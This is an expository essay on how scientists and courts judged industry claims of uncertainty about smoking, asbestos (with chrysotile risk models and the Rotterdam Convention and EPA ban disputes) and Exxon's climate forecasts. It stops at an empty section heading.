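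In practice the requirement is usually stricter. Suppose a gene carried by 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20. With *b* at 1 and *d* at 19, the rate is 18.1 among smokers and 2.9 among non-smokers, a relative risk of only 6.2. Even this gene would leave part of the smokers' excess unexplained, and Fisher's twin data showed no sign of a difference that large. If the relative risk for smokers had been only 1.2, his objection would have stood, because many ordinary traits are 20 per cent more common among smokers.

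Cornfield's calculation showed how strongly such a factor would have to be associated with smoking, but did not prove that none existed. Other evidence made one seem unlikely. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and was lower among people who had quit, so the factor would have to vary with both how much people smoked and whether they had quit. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* identifies time trends as the main evidence against it. Lung cancer had increased over a few decades, after smoking became widespread, and the genes of a population do not change that fast. Some other new exposure, such as car exhaust, could have spread over the same years, but it would also have had to be nine times as common among smokers. A study of identical twins in which one smoked and the other did not found more lung cancer in the smokers, but not until 1996.

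Action against smoking did not have to wait for studies of twins. In *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, Korteweg (1956) had already said that mathematical proof would never be possible. He thought action required strong indications that smoking was an important cause of cancer, and that it be very unlikely that something else was the main cause. He argued that each failed attempt to show that smoking was not to blame made an unknown cause less likely.

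By 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee had 25 case-control studies with a combined odds ratio of 5.43, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. Seven studies that followed people over time gave smokers a combined lung cancer death rate 10.8 times that of non-smokers. The committee set aside two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths. The company had compared its own workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not know which of its workers smoked.

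The industry went on using Fisher's hypothesis. In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the Tobacco Institute, wrote in a memo to the institute's president that the industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (quoted from the court record by SourceWatch). Panzer thought this no longer worked on the public, who needed believable alternatives. He recommended two: that smokers differ from non-smokers in their constitution, and that many factors contribute to the diseases blamed on smoking. Fisher had raised the first as a question for research, and Cornfield's group had worked out what would have to hold for it to be true 13 years before Panzer's memo.

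S. J. Green, a former research director at British American Tobacco, came to reject the demand for proof before action. He called it "a formula for inaction and delay and usually the first reaction of the guilty", and thought decisions should rest on what was reasonable in the circumstances. His criticism of waiting for proof carries some weight because he had run a tobacco company's research. But his remark about the guilty is too sweeping, since Fisher asked for better evidence and Cornfield's group thought his objection deserved a serious answer.

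### United States v. Philip Morris

In September 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two industry bodies under a civil racketeering law, alleging a fifty-year scheme to deceive the public. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury in a trial that began in September 2004 and lasted about nine months.

The two sides in the US government's racketeering lawsuit against the cigarette industry disagreed about what anyone could have known in 1954. The Justice Department asserted in *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* that science had established the link between smoking and lung cancer by the early 1950s. The companies argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the pledges in the *Frank Statement* were not false when made, and that they had kept them. Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino (2005) report in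 *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* that one of the companies' lawyers also called their position on causation in the 1960s reasonable.

The judge's findings differ from the government's on the date of the scientific consensus. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 "although no consensus had yet been reached", and that the Surgeon General's report represented the consensus in 1964. Some health authorities had accepted the link earlier, but on her dating the companies could truthfully have said in 1954 that scientists still disagreed. She nevertheless found that their joint campaign of false denial began in the 1950s, because she judged them by what they knew, and they were denying a link that they recognised in their internal documents.

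Kessler found fraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes her finding that various defendants suppressed research, destroyed documents and misused legal privilege to keep thousands of papers from plaintiffs and regulators. In the introduction to her opinion, reproduced in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), she wrote that lawyers played "an absolutely central role" at every stage. The Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that she fined Philip Morris $2.75 million before the trial because 11 of its executives had violated her order to preserve documents.

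The government had wanted the companies to give up an estimated $280 billion in revenue, but Kessler could not order this because an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only measures against future violations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* instead barred most of the companies from calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar" and from rebuilding the Council for Tobacco Research, which a 1998 settlement with the states had dissolved. It also required them to publish corrective statements about the health effects of smoking. The order did not apply to Liggett, the one large cigarette maker that had stayed out of the *Frank Statement*.

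In 2009 the appeals court upheld the companies' liability but sent parts of the order back to the lower court, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. After further appeals, the corrective advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Shops had to start displaying the corrective statements in 2023, 69 years after the *Frank Statement*.

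## What did asbestos companies know, and what did waiting for proof cost?

Decades before asbestos use peaked, doctors knew that the dust scars the lungs. The medical history in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, begins in 1924, when an English doctor described the scarring in a worker who had woven asbestos for twenty years. The British government investigated textile factories in 1928 and 1929, reported in 1930 and introduced dust regulations the next year. By the mid-1930s doctors everywhere accepted that the dust caused the disease, which they called asbestosis. But until 1969 the British rules covered only the dustiest factory processes, according to Tweedale's *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (2007). The rules did not protect the men who cut and fitted asbestos insulation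 in ships and buildings.

The evidence on cancer came later and was weaker at first. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes three German papers of 1938 that linked asbestosis with lung cancer. One paper suggested that about 12 per cent of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and reported that inhaling asbestos produced lung tumours in mice. In 1943 Germany began compensating workers who had both diseases.

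### The Simpson letters

Sumner Simpson was president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American maker of asbestos products, and Vandiver Brown was an attorney at its competitor Johns-Manville. In 1935 an editor at the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Simpson for permission to publish an article on asbestosis. On 1 October Simpson wrote to Brown, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". In the longer passage quoted in *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's collection of company letters, Simpson added that British trade magazines had already run articles on the disease, and that *Asbestos* had been decent about not reprinting them. Brown agreed that asbestosis should receive "the minimum of publicity", according to The Asbestos Podcast's *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better*, which also comes from a law firm.

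The letters came out of Raybestos-Manhattan's files during a lawsuit in the 1970s. A 1978 news report, reprinted by Common Dreams (2024), quotes a judge who saw in them "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s to downplay" the danger, for fear of lawsuits. He also found that the two companies had exercised "an editorial prerogative" over research they paid for.

The letters show two executives trying to keep information about asbestosis from American readers, including their own workers. They do not show that the companies had secret knowledge of the disease, since Simpson was discussing articles already in print in Britain. The letters do not mention cancer.

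### The Saranac mice

From 1929 Johns-Manville paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York, and other companies later contributed. In 1936 Brown told Leroy Gardner, the laboratory's director, that the companies funding the work would own the results and decide whether and how to publish them.

In 1943 Gardner reported lung tumours in mice that had breathed asbestos dust. The laboratory completed a report on its asbestos work in September 1948, after Gardner's death, and Brown circulated it with his comments. Keasbey & Mattison (1948), another asbestos company, thanked Brown for the report and comments in a confidential letter and accepted an invitation to lunch in the Johns-Manville board room that November. The laboratory left the tumours out of the report it published in 1951.

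Gardner's result was a warning but fell well short of proof, because some strains of mice readily develop tumours without asbestos. According to The Asbestos Podcast, his successor, Arthur Vorwald, used cancer-resistant mice and still found tumours 5.7 times as often in the exposed animals, but ended the study before the tumours could fully develop. Science for the People's *Asbestos* adds that a US government institute later judged the Saranac work too poor to use in setting a safety standard. An honest editor might therefore have doubted the tumour findings, but could still have printed them with a caution. Under the contract, the decision lay with companies that stood to lose by publication. *The silence* (Lilienfeld, 1991) concludes that the industry systematically developed evidence on cancer and then suppressed it.

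### Doll in Rochdale, Selikoff in New York

In 1953 Turner & Newall, the largest British asbestos company, asked Richard Doll to assess lung cancer at its textile factory in Rochdale. Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in places where they might be exposed to asbestos. Thirty-nine died, compared with 15.4 expected from national rates. Eleven of the deaths were from lung cancer, about 14 times the 0.8 expected. The numbers were small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

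The company tried to stop the paper, but Doll published it in 1955. His later drafts suggested that the 1931 regulations had removed the cancer hazard. Historians disagree about these revisions. Some writers attribute them to company pressure, a suggestion Tweedale reports without endorsing. An update in the 1960s said that the hazards had possibly been "completely eliminated" but that nobody could yet say so with confidence. The company preferred the claim of elimination to the caveat. Only 198 men in the study had worked in the factory for 20 or more years by 1961. Doll and the statistician Julian Peto later found extra lung cancers among workers first exposed after 1933.

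Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, used a trade union's records instead of a company's to study insulators in New York and New Jersey, whom no single employer kept track of. He presented two studies at the New York Academy of Sciences in October 1964, with figures given in The Asbestos Podcast's *Selikoff's Warning*. In the first, his team examined 1,117 of the union's 1,522 members. Of the 392 with 20 or more years in the trade, 339 (86 per cent) had signs of asbestosis on X-ray. The second covered 307 deaths among insulators. Lung cancer had killed about seven times as many as expected, and ten had died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is extremely rare in people never exposed to asbestos.

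### What the companies' defenders say

In court, manufacturers relied on the state-of-the-art defence. According to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), they argued that even leading scientists could not have known that asbestos was dangerous to users at the concentrations their products released. This claim was narrower than saying nobody knew asbestos was harmful, and the manufacturers had some evidence for it. A 1945 survey of insulators in US Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and described the work as "relatively safe". In 1947 a body of industrial hygienists recommended a limit on dust, which implied that work below the limit was acceptable.

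But 95 per cent of the shipyard men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years or more to appear. The survey warned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases. The Fifth Circuit noted that none of the manufacturers Clarence Borel sued had ever measured whether insulators' exposure exceeded the recommended limit. The manufacturers were therefore partly responsible for their own uncertainty about the dose.

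Scholars also disagree about which records count. Egilman objects that some defenders of the industry review only the published literature, when manufacturers also had confidential animal studies and dust measurements. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* argues that there was never a legitimate scientific dispute about asbestos and cancer. That seems too strong for the 1940s, when the human evidence consisted mostly of autopsies and small groups of patients. The claim is much more persuasive for the years after 1955. But the companies did not need proof of cancer to control the dust. Asbestosis was reason enough, and less dust would also have meant fewer cancers.

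### Why waiting for deaths costs so much

The standard model of mesothelioma comes from Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, who studied deaths among 17,800 North American insulators between 1967 and 1979. They found that the yearly death rate depends on the time since a worker's first exposure:

death rate = *b* × *t*^*k*

Here *t* is the number of years since first exposure, and *b* depends on how much asbestos the workers breathed and of what type. For men first exposed between 1922 and 1946, *k* was estimated at 3.2 and *b* at 4.37 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 2.3 deaths a year per 1,000 men thirty years after first exposure. Doubling the time multiplies the rate by about nine. The exponent is uncertain, and the researchers preferred to describe it as "between 3 and 4". Age itself made little difference, but people exposed young have more years ahead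 of them. A man first exposed at 20 had about a 15 per cent chance of dying of mesothelioma before 80, compared with less than 1 per cent for a man first exposed at 50.

Suppose an industry hires 1,000 men aged 20 every year and exposes each of them heavily for a short time, enough to give them the same *b* as the insulators. (This is realistic, because workers at one American factory had a slightly higher *b* after quite brief exposures.) Ignoring other causes of death, one man's accumulated risk after *t* years is *b* × *t*^4.2 / 4.2. Adding up the yearly intakes, the number of deaths in the first *T* years is

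1,000 × *b* × *T*^5.2 / (4.2 × 5.2)

Mesothelioma will eventually kill 15 per cent of everyone hired.

| Years of hiring | Men exposed | Deaths so far | Deaths still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 12 | about 2,990 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 96 | about 4,400 |
| 40 | 40,000 | 430 | about 5,570 |

After 20 years, 12 men have died. Without asbestos there would probably have been no deaths, so a researcher with a complete register could see the excess. If the industry closed at that point, about 2,990 of its former workers would still die of the disease, or about 250 for every death so far. Each further year of hiring while the company asks for better evidence adds another 150 deaths. If the exponent is 2.5 and the death rate at 30 years stays the same, the figures become 21 deaths so far and almost 2,400 to come. In a trade where men stay for decades, closing would help some of those already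 hired, because longer exposure raises the risk.

When the Wittenoom asbestos mine in Western Australia closed in the 1960s, doctors had reported one case of mesothelioma among its workers, in 1960. The second came in 1969. By the end of 2008 there had been 316 cases in men and 13 in women, according to *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*, and the average time from first exposure to diagnosis was 35 years.

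### Britain's imports and deaths

In Britain, mesothelioma deaths peaked about 40 years after asbestos imports did. The two can be compared nationally because Britain imported its asbestos and has counted mesothelioma deaths since 1968. Imports rose from 69,300 tonnes in 1945 to a peak of 198,100 in 1973, according to figures a minister gave the UK Parliament. In 1968 the country imported 178,300 tonnes, and 153 people died of mesothelioma. By 1998 imports had fallen to 1,841 tonnes, as another minister told the UK Parliament (1999), but deaths were still rising, reaching 1,848 in 2001. They averaged 2,508 a year from 2011 to 2020 before falling to 2,146 in 2024, according to *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) from HSE, the national safety regulator.

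Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005), in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, fitted a version of the power law to deaths up to 2001. Their exponent was lower, at 2.6, partly because they counted time from ten years after exposure. They estimated past exposure from those same deaths, so the close fit is weak evidence for the model. Comparing the estimated exposure with actual imports is a better test. The two curves agreed well, but only after the researchers gave the most common type of asbestos no weight.

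In 2005, Hodgson and colleagues predicted that deaths would peak at between 1,950 and 2,450 a year sometime from 2011 to 2015. They got the timing about right but slightly underestimated the peak. They also estimated that deaths from 1968 to 2050 would total roughly 90,000. The 153 deaths in 1968 made up less than 0.2% of that total. Some of the later deaths were still preventable in 1968, since Britain went on importing more than 110,000 tonnes of asbestos a year until at least 1979.

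### Borel v. Fibreboard

Clarence Borel worked as an insulator, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed that it "dissolves as it hits your lungs". In 1969 doctors told him he had asbestosis, and the next year they found mesothelioma. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial. The jury awarded $79,436.24 against the six companies still in the case, and they appealed.

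The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulators until about 1968. They also argued that the danger was obvious to the insulators, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the first and that the court called disingenuous. The court relied on published medical work and on witnesses, including one of the companies' own experts, who agreed that the danger of asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s.

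In *Borel*, the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in 1973 and held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must therefore keep up with the science. It must also test its product as thoroughly as the possible danger warrants, and may not wait for others "to sound the hue and cry". A company that never looked for harm cannot use the lack of findings as a defense. The ruling conflicts with Robert Kehoe's position on leaded gasoline, that critics must provide the evidence.

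A manufacturer must also pass on what it knows, or should know, to the people who use the product, and telling the contractor who employs them is not necessarily enough. The ruling covers only dangers that a careful expert could have foreseen, and the jury did not find any of the companies grossly negligent. The court did not say that they should have stopped selling asbestos insulation, whose usefulness might outweigh its risks, but it did say that an insulator had the right to decide whether to take those risks. Borel had testified that he never really knew how dangerous the dust was, and that he "would have gotten out of it" if he had known.

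## Is chrysotile asbestos safe at controlled doses?

After rulings like *Borel*, asbestos companies could hardly deny that their dust was dangerous. Those that stayed in business argued that most of the danger came from other types of asbestos and from the high doses of the past. They said people could work safely with chrysotile if employers kept the dust down, which producers call "controlled use".

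Asbestos is a commercial name for several fibrous minerals. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, has curly, flexible fibres. Amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue) are amphiboles, which have straight, stiff fibres. Nearly all the asbestos on sale today is chrysotile. Russia mines the most, and a single mine in the Ural town of Asbest produces more than 20 per cent of the world's supply, according to IARC's *Cancer mortality in chrysotile miners and millers, Russian Federation* (2024). Kazakhstan, China and Brazil mine most of the rest. The main buyers are in Asia, including India, and most of the fibre goes into cement roofing sheets and pipes.

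### The case for controlled use

The argument starts with how long fibres stay in the lung. Chrysotile fibres tend to split, break into shorter pieces and dissolve, while amphibole fibres can stay for decades. If the lungs clear half their chrysotile every three months, the load in a man who breathes the same dust every working day will level off at a little over four months' worth, however long he keeps the job. If the fibres never cleared, he would carry thirty years' worth after thirty years, about 80 times as much.

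In *The quantitative risks of mesothelioma and lung cancer* (2000), Hodgson and Darnton reviewed studies of workers whose average exposure they could estimate. They concluded that, at equal exposure, the risks of mesothelioma from chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite were roughly in the ratio 1:100:500. When Hodgson and other colleagues later modelled British mesothelioma deaths, their exposure curve matched the country's asbestos imports only if they gave chrysotile no weight.

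Hodgson and Darnton estimated the risk of lung cancer per fibre-year of exposure, which is the amount a worker accumulates in one year in air with one fibre per millilitre. Each fibre-year of amosite or crocidolite raised the risk by about 5 per cent. For chrysotile, their best estimate was 0.1 per cent, and the highest figure they thought reasonable was 0.5 per cent.

Workers can keep the dose small by wetting the material, cutting it under extraction fans and wearing respirators, and cement holds the fibres in place once a sheet is on the roof. Forty years at the American workplace limit of 0.1 fibres per millilitre adds up to 4 fibre-years, which on the best estimate raises the risk of lung cancer by 0.4 per cent. If 7 per cent of the exposed men would die of lung cancer anyway, that is one extra death among about 3,600 men. A reasonable person could accept that risk, because roofers are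 much more likely to die in a fall and a cheap roof that lasts for decades is worth a lot to a poor household.

### Lung cancer in chrysotile workers

IARC concluded in 2009 that all forms of asbestos cause cancer in people, which rules out the claim that chrysotile is harmless. The conclusion does not settle the argument over controlled use, because IARC was identifying a hazard and the producers are arguing about the risk at low doses.

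Fast clearance doesn't settle whether controlled doses are safe either. The man in the example above always has some chrysotile in his lungs while he keeps the job. No one knows whether the damage depends on the amount in the lungs at a given moment or on the total that has passed through them. Researchers can check the mechanistic evidence on clearance against decades of mortality data.

In some workforces, lung cancer deaths point to a much larger risk than the best estimate. *Exposure-response estimate for lung cancer and asbestosis* covers a Chinese factory whose workers handled mostly chrysotile. After adjustment for smoking and age, the most heavily exposed workers had nearly six times the risk of dying of lung cancer. If risk rose by the best estimate of 0.1 per cent per fibre-year, a sixfold risk would require 5,000 fibre-years of exposure. A quarter of the workers had more than about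 550, but probably few came near 5,000.

In older studies, textile workers in the Carolinas had a far higher risk per fibre-year than chrysotile miners in Quebec. Hodgson and Darnton treated the Carolina result as untypical when they chose their estimate. The Quebec mining industry had helped pay for the study of its miners, while US government scientists did much of the Carolina work. But the difference in risk may be real. *Increased lung cancer mortality among chrysotile asbestos textile workers* linked the deaths more strongly to long, thin fibres, which spin well. Producers can fairly reply that cement factories use shorter fibres. If length and width strongly affect risk, though, a limit that only counts fibres will allow more risk in some workplaces than in others.

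### The miners of Asbest

*Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories* (Olsson, Schüz and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering 30,445 people who worked for at least a year at the mine and factories in Asbest between 1975 and 2010. The researchers estimated each person's exposure from more than 90,000 dust measurements, the oldest from 1951. Lung cancer deaths among the men were 20 per cent above the number expected from death rates in the surrounding region. In the table, exposure is dust concentration in milligrams per cubic metre multiplied by years of work.

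| Men's dust exposure | Lung cancer deaths | Ratio to expected deaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 89 | 1.02 | 0.82 to 1.25 |
| 20 to 65 | 155 | 1.11 | 0.94 to 1.30 |
| 65 to 150 | 209 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |
| Over 150 | 108 | 1.30 | 1.07 to 1.57 |

These ratios probably understate the effect of the dust, because the company hired healthy people and kept checking their health. The men's death rate from all causes was 14 per cent below the region's. Measured against that lower overall rate, their lung cancer rate was 39 per cent higher than expected. An earlier analysis of the same workers also found that mesothelioma deaths increased with chrysotile exposure, from 40 fibre-years upward. In other countries, the lung cancer ratio for chrysotile miners has ranged from 1.14 in Italy, which could be due to chance, to 4.69 in China.

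Part of the study supports the producers. Among men hired before 1975 who stayed at least fifteen years, those in the dusty factories had 39 per cent more lung cancer deaths than those in the open-pit mine. Olsson and colleagues found no significant difference among men hired later, which they think is probably due to better dust control in the factories. This is evidence that controls can work, but it is limited. Only 14 of the factory men hired from 1975 onwards had died of lung cancer by 2015, when many were probably still too young for the disease to have appeared. The miners were also breathing chrysotile, so a similar death rate among the factory men doesn't show that the factories had become safe.

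The Russian health ministry paid for the study, and Russia has opposed international trade controls on chrysotile. A Moscow institute supplied the dust readings and death certificates. IARC agreed to take part only under strict quality control, including yearly visits by an outside board, and IARC staff coded the causes of death and linked them to the exposures. These checks would catch many errors, but they could not recover any dust readings that mine managers had failed to record decades earlier. The researchers still found extra cancers, so if the funding biased the result towards safety, the true risk is higher than they reported.

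### Below the lowest measured dose

The men exposed to the least dust had almost exactly the regional lung cancer rate. *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners* (Wang, Yano and colleagues, 2013), which covers 1,539 miners over 26 years, also reports no excess lung cancer below 20 fibre-years of exposure. Producers can read both findings as evidence of a threshold, a dose below which chrysotile does no harm.

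Researchers usually estimate the risk at low doses by carrying a straight line down from higher ones:

relative risk = 1 + *K* × dose

Linear risk models take *K*, the excess risk per unit of exposure, from heavily exposed workers and assume that it stays the same down to zero. Suppose the men in the top group at Asbest averaged 200 units of dust. Their 30 per cent excess works out at 0.15 per cent per unit, so a man with 10 units should have an excess of 1.5 per cent, or a ratio of 1.015. If there is a threshold at 50 units, his ratio should be 1.00. The observed ratio in the lowest group was 1.02, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.25, which is consistent with both predictions.

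More data would help, but distinguishing 1.015 from 1.00 would require about 17,000 expected deaths, and the lowest group had 87. The interval extends about 1.96/√*E* on either side of the estimate, where *E* is the number of expected deaths, and that margin would have to be smaller than 0.015.

Even 17,000 would not be enough if smoking habits differed slightly between the groups being compared. In a 2017 survey, 66 per cent of the men who worked or had worked at Asbest smoked. If smokers have ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a workforce with 67 per cent smokers will have 1.3 per cent more lung cancer than one with 66 per cent. That is nearly as large as the whole effect the researchers were looking for. Cornfield's argument could be used to defend the finding of a ninefold risk from cigarettes, but it does not work for a risk this small.

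The relationship between dose and risk may not be a straight line. Hodgson and Darnton found that, in the best fit for lung cancer from amphiboles, risk rose faster than in proportion to dose but more slowly than the square of the dose. If risk rises with the square, a tenth of the dose carries a hundredth of the risk, and a straight line would overestimate the risk at low doses. But the risk of mesothelioma of the lung lining seemed to rise less than in proportion to dose. If it rises with the square root, a tenth of the dose still carries about a third of the risk, and a straight line would underestimate it. Hodgson and Darnton thought a straight line remained arguable for both diseases.

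"Not shown to be harmful at this dose" is a much weaker claim than "shown to be safe". About 7 per cent of the deaths among the Asbest men were from lung cancer. At that rate, the 25 per cent increase at the top of the lowest group's interval would mean 17 extra deaths per 1,000 men, and the study is compatible with both that number and zero. A company that wants to call a dose safe should say how many extra deaths it would tolerate, and then produce data that make a larger number unlikely. A company could do this even though nobody can prove that the number is zero.

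### Builders and repairers

Whatever the risk at a controlled dose, someone has to keep exposure at that level. The company in Asbest measured dust for decades and gave its workers regular medical checks, but a person cutting a cement sheet on a roof usually has no dust monitor and may not know that the sheet contains asbestos. Alice Hamilton raised the same problem with leaded gasoline in 1925.

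HSE's *Occupational, domestic and environmental mesothelioma risks in Britain* drew on interviews with more than 600 mesothelioma patients and 1,400 healthy people about their work. It reports that about one in 17 British men born in the 1940s who spent more than ten years as carpenters before they were 30 will die of the disease. Much of the insulation board they sawed contained amosite, so the figure greatly overstates what chrysotile alone would have done. It is still good evidence about controls, because these men worked in a country that had regulated asbestos factories since 1931.

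Asbestos products also remain in use long after the company has lost control of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in 2024 that asbestos insulation in an old building presents no risk to the occupants if nobody disturbs it, but that disturbing and handling old asbestos presents an unreasonable risk. Asbestos-cement roof sheets will eventually crack, and somebody will have to take them down. Controlled use is plausible in a well-run factory with inspectors, but unlikely for products that builders will handle over fifty years.

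### The Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention is a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, with 167 parties. If the parties list a chemical, exporters must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it. According to the convention's draft meeting report (2025), delegates debating other chemicals repeatedly pointed out that listing is not a ban. Listing chrysotile would give a country that imports roofing sheets the information and the formal right to refuse.

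The parties to the Rotterdam Convention agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria for listing. But listing requires consensus, so a single party can block it, and Canada, Russia, India and several others did so that year. In 2011, Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected (Insurance Journal, 2011). At another meeting, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria objected, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. Several of these countries mined chrysotile or bought large quantities of it.

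In 2023 supporters tried to get round the veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals whose listing had failed, but they narrowly missed the three-quarters majority they needed. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), many parties supported listing chrysotile at the latest meeting, in Geneva in 2025, but six opposed it, and the question went onto the agenda of the next meeting. Kazakhstan proposed that the parties could drop any item they had failed to complete after three ordinary meetings, which would have allowed a country to end the matter by objecting three times, but it withdrew the idea.

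More research could hardly resolve this dispute, because the parties have agreed since 2006 that chrysotile meets the criteria for listing. A government might still object for honest economic reasons. Some delegates said that listing other chemicals raises costs and acts as an indirect trade barrier, but this gives no reason to think that chrysotile is safe.

### The American ban

The EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the rule in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The law then required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection, and the court held that the agency had not properly weighed alternatives short of a ban. Five types of product and any new uses of asbestos remained banned. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016.

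In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile after finding unreasonable risks to workers, consumers and bystanders. Imports for making chlorine had to stop at once. EPA's *Risk Management for Asbestos, Part 1* explains that the eight chlorine plants still using asbestos got at least five years to convert, and a company converting three plants could take up to twelve years for the last one. Most sheet gaskets got two years, and brake products six months. Employers must follow strict workplace rules during the longer phase-outs, so the agency accepted controlled use for a limited time, in places it could inspect.

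Chemical companies wanted that arrangement to be permanent. In a court filing, the American Chemistry Council (2026) and its allies argued that the ban went beyond "the extent necessary" and that the EPA had considered no real alternative. In June 2025 the EPA had seemed to agree, telling the court that workplace protections might be enough and that writing new rules would take about 30 months. After an outcry it dropped the plan in July, as Phillis and St. John (2025) reported in *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban*, and said it would defend the ban.

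Unions and health groups had also sued, because they thought the rule was too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge. Judge Engelhardt held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) that none of the challengers had standing, because none had properly shown an injury that the court could remedy. The industry groups had written almost nothing about standing. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the steelworkers' union described thousands of exposed workers without naming one. A firefighters' union cited data showing that firefighters have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the judges called its claim of increased risk vague conjecture.

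The ban therefore stands, but the court did not decide whether the EPA was right to reject controlled use. Another panel of the court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits, and Engelhardt declined to discuss what that ruling might mean for future challenges.

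## What did Exxon and other firms know while they professed uncertainty?

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, showed the company's Management Committee a graph of the Earth's temperature over 150,000 years. The graph ended with carbon dioxide from fossil fuels making the planet hotter than at any earlier point. In 2000, a year after Exxon merged with Mobil, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not yet "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change" to make reasonable predictions or justify drastic measures.

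Black could not compare an exposed group with an unexposed one, as doctors who studied asbestos workers could, because there is only one planet. In 1977 the warming was also still too small to distinguish from natural variation. Exxon's scientists relied on physics and models, so the company's knowledge consisted of forecasts, and it matters how accurate those were and how confident the scientists were in them.

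### Scoring the forecasts

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts with the temperatures that followed. The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and kept every one that projected both future temperatures and the greenhouse gases behind them. This left 12 documents from 1977 to 2003, seven of them internal memos, containing 16 projections. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with university researchers, and had taken the other four from published work. Using every projection they found guarded against selecting only lucky guesses, although the public archives may be incomplete.

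They fitted a straight line to each projection, from its publication to 2019 or its last year, whichever came first, and another to the observed temperatures. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero.

A model can pass this test by luck if it assumes too much carbon dioxide and too little warming from each tonne. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison, which divides the warming by the *forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre:

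forcing = 5.35 × ln(later CO₂ / earlier CO₂)

warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × warming / forcing

If carbon dioxide rises from 340 to 410 parts per million, the forcing is 1.0 watt per square meter. A model that projects 0.6°C of warming from that rise implies about 2.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the researchers could compare with the figure implied by observed temperatures.

On the first comparison, 10 of the 16 projections were accurate, or 63 per cent. Some of the 16 were high and low scenarios from the same graph. If each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 were accurate, or 83 per cent. The second comparison gives 75 per cent either way. The published range of 63 to 83 per cent therefore depends partly on whether scenarios from the same graph are counted separately.

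Vague forecasts also find these tests easier, because wide error bars leave more room for agreement. The two graphs that failed the first comparison were among only three without any error bars. A *skill score* avoids this problem by asking how much better a projection did than a forecast of no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of the no-warming forecast)

If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade, a projection of 0.25°C scores 75 per cent. The 16 projections averaged 67 per cent, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 per cent. Eighteen academic and government projections averaged 69 per cent. The three scenarios that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Exxon's earliest projection overestimated the warming and scored poorly.

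Exxon's scientists projected average warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, while independent projections averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C. Two of the independent projections also appear in Exxon's set, but leaving them out made almost no difference.

A forecast can come true even if the people who made it did not know that it would, so the error bars are better evidence of what Exxon's scientists believed at the time. The company's average projection had an uncertainty of about 21 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the independent ones. Exxon's scientists were unsure how much the planet would warm, but Supran and colleagues point out that the company's range excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming.

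### The doubts inside the company

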